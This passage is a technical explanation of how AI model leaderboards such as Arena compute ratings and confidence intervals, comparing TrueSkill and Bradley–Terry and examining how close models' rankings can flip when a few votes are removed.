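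Gaussian noise cannot explain TrueSkill's lead over Hopkins and May, because both methods assume it. TrueSkill also selected its own training pairs, favouring systems with similar ratings, while the other two methods received random pairs. Its selections were spread widely early in training, but by the last fifth most were between close neighbours. The experiment therefore tested TrueSkill's rating method together with its way of selecting pairs. Bradley–Terry ratings could be used to select close pairs in the same way, but the experiment did not include them.

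The settings make the experiment even less informative about the error curve. Sakaguchi and colleagues switched off drift and made the performance noise β grow with the number of comparisons, so that the order of comparisons would matter less. With 6,400 comparisons and a starting σ of 0.5, their formula gives β = 40. A system with a one-point lead, twice the starting σ, has only a 50.7 percent chance of performing better. At that setting, the updates barely depend on the current ratings and use only the nearly straight middle of the curve, where a logistic curve would behave the same way.

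The more practical result was that TrueSkill needed fewer human comparisons. For French–English, it put the 13 systems in the same order with 1,000 comparisons as with 25,000. It also found more statistically distinct groups among them than the other two methods did with the same number of comparisons. The official evaluation had used about 80,000 comparisons to form eight groups.

WMT used TrueSkill for its rankings from 2014 to 2016, according to Machine Translate's *Human evaluation metrics*. Since 2017 it has mainly used average scores, adjusted for how generously each judge scores. Judges now score individual translations, and those scores can be averaged without a model of which system beats which.

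### Both curves in one online algorithm

A cleaner test would keep TrueSkill's skill distributions and online procedure and replace only its win-probability curve. Weng and Lin (2011), in *A Bayesian Approximation Method for Online Ranking*, made this possible with simple update rules for both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. Their method breaks a game between several teams into two-team games and needs no numerical integration. On game data, they found that its accuracy was competitive with TrueSkill's, while its code was much shorter and ran much faster.

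For a vote between two AI models, the two versions can be written side by side. With t and c as in TrueSkill's formulas and L for the logistic function, the winner's rating rises by

normal curve: (σ₁²/c) · v(t)

logistic curve: (σ₁²/c) · a · (1 − L(a·t))

The constant a, about 1.60, gives the two curves the same slope at even odds, so the winner of an even match gains 0.80 times σ₁²/c under either curve. Without a, the gain under the logistic curve would be 0.50 times σ₁²/c.

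With the slopes matched, two newcomers at the default settings each move by 4.2 points after their first match under either curve. The rules differ most after an upset. If the winner's rating was 2c below the loser's, it rises by 2.37σ₁²/c under the normal curve and 1.53σ₁²/c under the logistic one. For two established models, 2c is a gap of about 550 Elo points.

The difference is very small near the top of a leaderboard. In LMArena's sample, o3 is 45 Elo points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. If o3 wins and both ratings are well established, the two multipliers are 0.904 and 0.901.

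## Confidence intervals and rank reversals between close models

Near the top of a leaderboard, changing the error curve is likely to reorder only models with nearly equal ratings, and the votes often don't determine the order of those models under either curve. Arena shows this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval around each rating, while TrueSkill uses a standard deviation, σ.

### How Arena calculates its intervals

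LMSYS considered two methods for computing confidence intervals in its 2024 paper. The bootstrap refits the ratings to resampled votes, while the sandwich estimate gets the variance from a formula after a single fit. LMSYS chose the sandwich estimate because it gave narrower intervals in large simulated samples, but the public leaderboard kept the bootstrap for another year. In July 2025, Arena replaced the bootstrap with a closed-form sandwich-type calculation after checking that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals.

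The full formula uses matrices, but they reduce to ordinary numbers for one model that faces opponents of known rating. With hₜ for the result of vote t, pₜ for the predicted chance of a win and wₜ for the vote's weight, the variance of the rating in logits is

V = Σ wₜ²(hₜ − pₜ)² / [Σ wₜpₜ(1 − pₜ)]²

The numerator measures how far the actual results scatter around the predictions, and the denominator measures how much information the votes give about the rating. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, (hₜ − pₜ)² averages pₜ(1 − pₜ) for decisive votes. The sandwich estimator doesn't assume this, so the interval remains valid for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rating even when the model is only roughly right.

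Weighting votes unequally makes the ratings less precise. If half the votes have weight 1 and half have weight 4, the ratings are as precise as they would be with 74 percent as many equally weighted votes. Arena warned in 2025 that its new weights would widen the confidence intervals for this reason.

### The standard error of one rating

Suppose a model has n decisive votes at even odds, all with equal weight. Each (hₜ − pₜ)² is then ¼, and so is each pₜ(1 − pₜ), which gives

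V = (n/4)/(n/4)² = 4/n

The standard error is therefore 2/√n logits, or about 347/√n Elo points. After 10,000 votes it is 3.5 points, and halving it takes four times as many votes.

Arena publishes a version of its text leaderboard without ties, which allows a check of this formula against real intervals from mid-November 2026:

| Model | Decisive votes | 1.96 × 347/√n | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
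| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,309 | ±11.8 | ±13 |
| Muse Wonder | 9,426 | ±7.0 | ±8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15,792 | ±5.4 | ±7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34,368 | ±3.7 | ±5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 64,350 | ±2.7 | ±4 |

The published intervals are 10 to 50 percent wider. Some of the extra width must come from the weights, uneven pairings and uncertainty about the opponents' ratings.

With ties included, Carbon's interval shrinks from ±13 to ±10, because a tie that counts as half a win adds to the denominator of V and, at even odds, adds nothing to the numerator. But the ratings also move closer together. Carbon's lead over the DeepSeek model in 100th place falls from 113 points to 87, about the same proportional drop as in the interval. Including ties therefore leaves the order about as uncertain as before. The shrinkage also suggests that Arena still counts ties as half-wins.

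### The gap between two models

If two models have 10,000 votes each and independent errors, the gap between their ratings has a standard error of √2 × 3.47, or 4.9 points. Suppose one leads by 5 points. With a flat prior, which treats every gap as equally likely before the votes, the chance that the leader is really better is Φ(5/4.9), or about 85 percent. If models near the top usually differ by only about 10 points, a prior with that standard deviation lowers the chance to 82 percent.

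Ranking two close models takes fewer votes when voters compare them directly. By the same formula, a gap estimated from m direct votes has a standard error of 347/√m points. If the m votes are instead split evenly between the two models against other opponents, the standard error doubles, so it takes four indirect votes to match the precision of one direct vote. For a 5-point lead to equal two standard errors takes about 19,000 direct votes or 77,000 indirect ones. The 1.25-point lead of o3 over ChatGPT-4o in LMArena's sample would need about 309,000 direct votes to meet the same threshold. The variances that LMArena lists for the two models imply only about a 60 percent chance that o3 is really ahead.

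### Rank spreads and the top ten

Arena used to give each model a rank of 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena now sorts by score alone, gives every model its own rank, and prints a rank spread beside it. The ends of the spread are

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

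worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

The next table combines Arena's scores and intervals from mid-November 2026 with model names from its overview dated 18 November. The last column gives the chance that each model is really better than the next one down, assuming a flat prior and independent errors. These chances are approximate because Arena rounds the scores and intervals to whole points.

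| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread | Chance of being better than the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | 76% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 99.7% |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 82% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 79% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 65% |
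| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 | 63% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 | 62% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 | 92% |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 | 50% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 | – |

Eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten are smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The exception is the 11-point gap between Argon and Muse Wonder, which is about 2.8 standard errors. Carbon and Argon could swap places, but neither is likely to fall behind Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder could swap places with Opus 5.5 or Fable 5. The five Claude models in fourth to eighth place could be in almost any order, and either of the last two models could pass Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.7. About 18 of the 45 pairs in the top ten have gaps smaller than 1.96 standard errors.

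One of these swaps soon happened. On 18 November, Muse Spark 1.3 was one point ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four days and about 50,000 votes later, Arena listed Flash just ahead, with both models at 1,498. Claude Opus 4.6 without the High setting was 11th in the table with ties and ninth in the table without them, ahead of both Flash and Spark. Anyone who reran Arena's votes in TrueSkill that week and found these models in a different order would have learned very little about how using a normal curve affects the rankings.

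### Why overlapping intervals don't mean a tie

If two ratings have the same standard error s, their 95 percent intervals overlap until the gap between the ratings exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. The standard error of the gap is √2·s, so the difference is significant at the 5 percent level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2·s, or 2.77s. With 10,000 votes per model, these thresholds are 13.6 and 9.6 points, so a 12-point gap would be significant even though the intervals overlap.

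In the top ten, for example, the confidence intervals of Carbon and Muse Wonder overlap, because Carbon's lower bound is 1516 and Muse Wonder's upper bound is 1517. Yet Carbon's 15-point lead is 2.5 standard errors.

Arena's own definition of a tie is looser still, because it only requires two models' rank spreads to overlap. Argon's spread is 1–3 and Opus 5.5's is 3–10, so they count as tied, even though their confidence intervals don't overlap and their ratings differ by 15 points, or 3.8 standard errors.

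The calculations above treat the errors in the two ratings as independent. Direct votes between the models push these errors in opposite directions, because a lucky win raises one rating and lowers the other. If the two models had met only each other, the standard error of the gap would be the sum of their separate standard errors, and checking whether the intervals overlap would be the right test. This effect is usually small on a leaderboard with hundreds of models, but an exact test requires the covariance between the two ratings as well as their variances.

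There is also an error in the other direction, because the 95 percent applies to each interval individually. Even if everything else were perfect, about 21 of the 427 intervals on the November list would miss their targets. LMSYS points out in its paper that ranks depend on all the scores at once and strictly need wider, simultaneous intervals. A simple correction for 427 models would roughly double every interval, from the 1.96 standard errors used in LMArena's sample output to 3.85.

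### What TrueSkill's σ measures

If Arena collected votes from new voters and refitted the ratings many times, about 95 percent of the intervals for a given model would contain the rating that the fit approaches with unlimited votes. TrueSkill's σ is the standard deviation of a probability distribution over one model's skill. The range μ ± 1.96σ therefore has a 95 percent probability of containing that skill, provided that the prior, the drift and the assumed noise are all correct.

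With drift switched off and enough votes to outweigh the prior, TrueSkill's σ is nearly identical to the Bradley–Terry standard error. After n even matches against opponents of known skill, both are about 347/√n Elo points. For TrueSkill, this comes from σ = √π·β/√n, with the default β equal to 196 Elo points. The two agree because the logistic and Gaussian error curves are matched at even odds.

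The agreement no longer holds with the default drift, which keeps σ from falling below about 37 Elo points. A model with 10,000 votes then has a range of about ±72 points instead of ±7. On the November leaderboard, 72 points separates first place from 77th. The range includes both noise from online updates and an allowance for changes in skill, which a fixed model doesn't undergo.

TrueSkill's σ also depends very little on the outcomes of votes. When two evenly matched models are compared, σ shrinks by the same amount whichever wins, and a model with erratic results ends up with about the same σ as a consistent one. The sandwich formula uses the results, but this makes little difference near even odds, because (hₜ − pₜ)² is about ¼ for either a win or a loss. It matters more for ties and lopsided pairings.

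### How the conservative score reorders close models

TrueSkill leaderboards often rank by μ − 3σ, which penalises models with few votes. If an established model has 40,000 votes and a newcomer has 2,500, their standard errors without drift are about 1.7 and 6.9 points, so the penalties are 5.2 and 20.8. The newcomer's μ must therefore be about 16 points higher, the difference between the penalties, for it to rank above the established model.

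If the newcomer leads by only 10 points, it ranks second even though the chance that it is really better is about 92 percent. The rule in effect requires a chance above 98 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 16 points. If the 10-point lead holds as votes come in, the newcomer takes first place at about 4,700 votes, without any change in its estimated strength.

Ranking Bradley–Terry ratings by a lower bound produces the same reversal, without the normal curve or Bayesian updating. The standard errors in the example come from the Bradley–Terry formula. In the November table, subtracting three standard errors puts Carbon at about 1511 and Argon at 1514, so Argon takes first place. The size of the penalty also affects the ranking. In LMArena's sample, the May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro drops two places when the penalty is three standard errors, but only one, behind DeepSeek-R1, when models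 are sorted by the printed lower limits.

Arena's former ranking rule had the opposite bias, favoring models with wide intervals, because it ranked each model by what is now the best rank in its spread. In the November Bradley–Terry fit, Kimi K3 scores 1487 ± 4 and ranks 20th by score, while the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 1485 ± 10 and ranks 24th. The old rule would have put K3.1 Pro ahead on the same fit, because its best rank is 9 and K3's is 11. The conservative score, also computed from this fit, puts K3 ahead again by about 11 points.

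The best rule depends on the purpose. The conservative score suits a prize that should go only to a proven winner. If two models are otherwise equal, someone choosing one for everyday use should pick the one with the higher estimate, because it is more likely to be better.

### Errors outside both kinds of interval

Both σ and Arena's intervals measure sampling error, which shrinks with more votes, but neither measures how typical the voters or their prompts are. LMSYS expected its voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and noted that prompts typed into a chat page may not resemble professional use.

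To check the quality of its votes, Arena had two graduate students relabel a sample of battles, using a search engine to check facts. Arena's voters had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81 percent of the sampled battles, while the students preferred it in 89 and 87 percent. These win rates correspond to leads of about 254, 370 and 329 Elo points. The sample was small, but the difference of at least 75 points between the voters and each student is far larger than the confidence interval of any model in the top ten.

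The assumed statistical model can also be wrong. LMSYS confirmed in simulations that its intervals contain the true ratings about as often as they should, but it generated the simulated votes from the Bradley–Terry model itself. The sandwich estimator keeps the interval valid for the best-fitting rating, but it doesn't establish whether the higher-rated model would win a direct contest. In the earlier example with A, B, M and W, more votes increased the confidence in each curve's own ranking. Correlated performance among related models causes a smaller error of the same kind.

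Fang and colleagues note that most theory for these rating models also assumes that votes are independent and that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the AI models' strengths. On Arena, one person can cast many votes that reflect the same tastes, and ten such votes contain less information than ten from different people. Arena has also chosen pairs partly based on earlier results.

Arena's data cleaning can also move ratings. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for repeats of very common prompts, which removes about 10 percent of submitted votes, and in September 2025 it added a filter for people with anomalous voting patterns. Confidence intervals computed before such a change don't account for its effect. Deliberate manipulation is another risk. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, showed that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change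 the top ranks.

The highest score among close models tends to be too high. If ten equally good models each have a standard error of 3.5 points, the top score will be about 5 points too high on average. The problem is worse when a company tests many versions privately and publishes only the best result. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a study that found Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the top score would be about 10 points too high on average. When Arena has tested a model anonymously, it now labels the model's score preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release.

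### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the order of the top models. They could not test every possible subset of votes, so they fitted the Bradley–Terry model once and approximated each vote's contribution to the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that contributed most to the leader's lead and refitted the ratings. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search could miss a smaller set of votes that also reverses the order.

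Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.0035 percent) swapped the top two models, GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost those two votes to far weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Removing three votes changed which model was fifth.

These results are less alarming than the percentage makes them seem. At even odds, removing one of a model's n votes moves its rating by about 347/n points. The standard error is 347/√n, so removing √n votes that are all wins or all losses moves the rating by one standard error. For a model with 10,000 votes, that is only 100 votes. The share of votes needed therefore shrinks as a dataset grows, even for leads that are equally uncertain statistically.

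Removing two votes can reverse only a tiny lead. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing a loss in which it was a 95 percent favourite raises its rating by about 0.13 points. Removing two such losses raises it by about 0.26 points, while the standard error is 4.9 points. The two GPT-4 previews were effectively tied, and a confidence interval would also have shown this.

Huang and colleagues respond that interval-based ranks were also fragile. Under Arena's old rule, removing 29 votes, or 0.05 percent, changed which models shared first place. This is a fair criticism of the rule, because it had a sharp cut-off. A model gained or lost a share of first place when the end of its interval moved a fraction of a point past the end of another model's, even though the evidence had barely changed.

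Random deletions had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of the Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1 percent, it stayed first in 97. On the other eight datasets, which included basketball and tennis results, the leader stayed first in every 1 percent trial. But removing 17 chosen games out of 109,892 was enough to change the top basketball team, so the fragility is not limited to AI models or their voters.

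The most robust dataset was the human-judged version of MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions. Swapping its top two models required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions explain this robustness, but wider gaps between the models are at least as likely an explanation, since MT-Bench compared only six. Each model appeared in about 1,100 votes, so removing 92 can move a rating by nearly three standard errors.

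Huang and colleagues tested only Bradley–Terry fits. Upsets would change the rankings from a Gaussian fit somewhat more easily, because it gives them more weight. For the model with 5,000 votes, removing one loss in a comparison it had a 95 percent chance of winning would raise its rating by about 0.18 points under the Gaussian fit, compared with 0.13 under Bradley–Terry.
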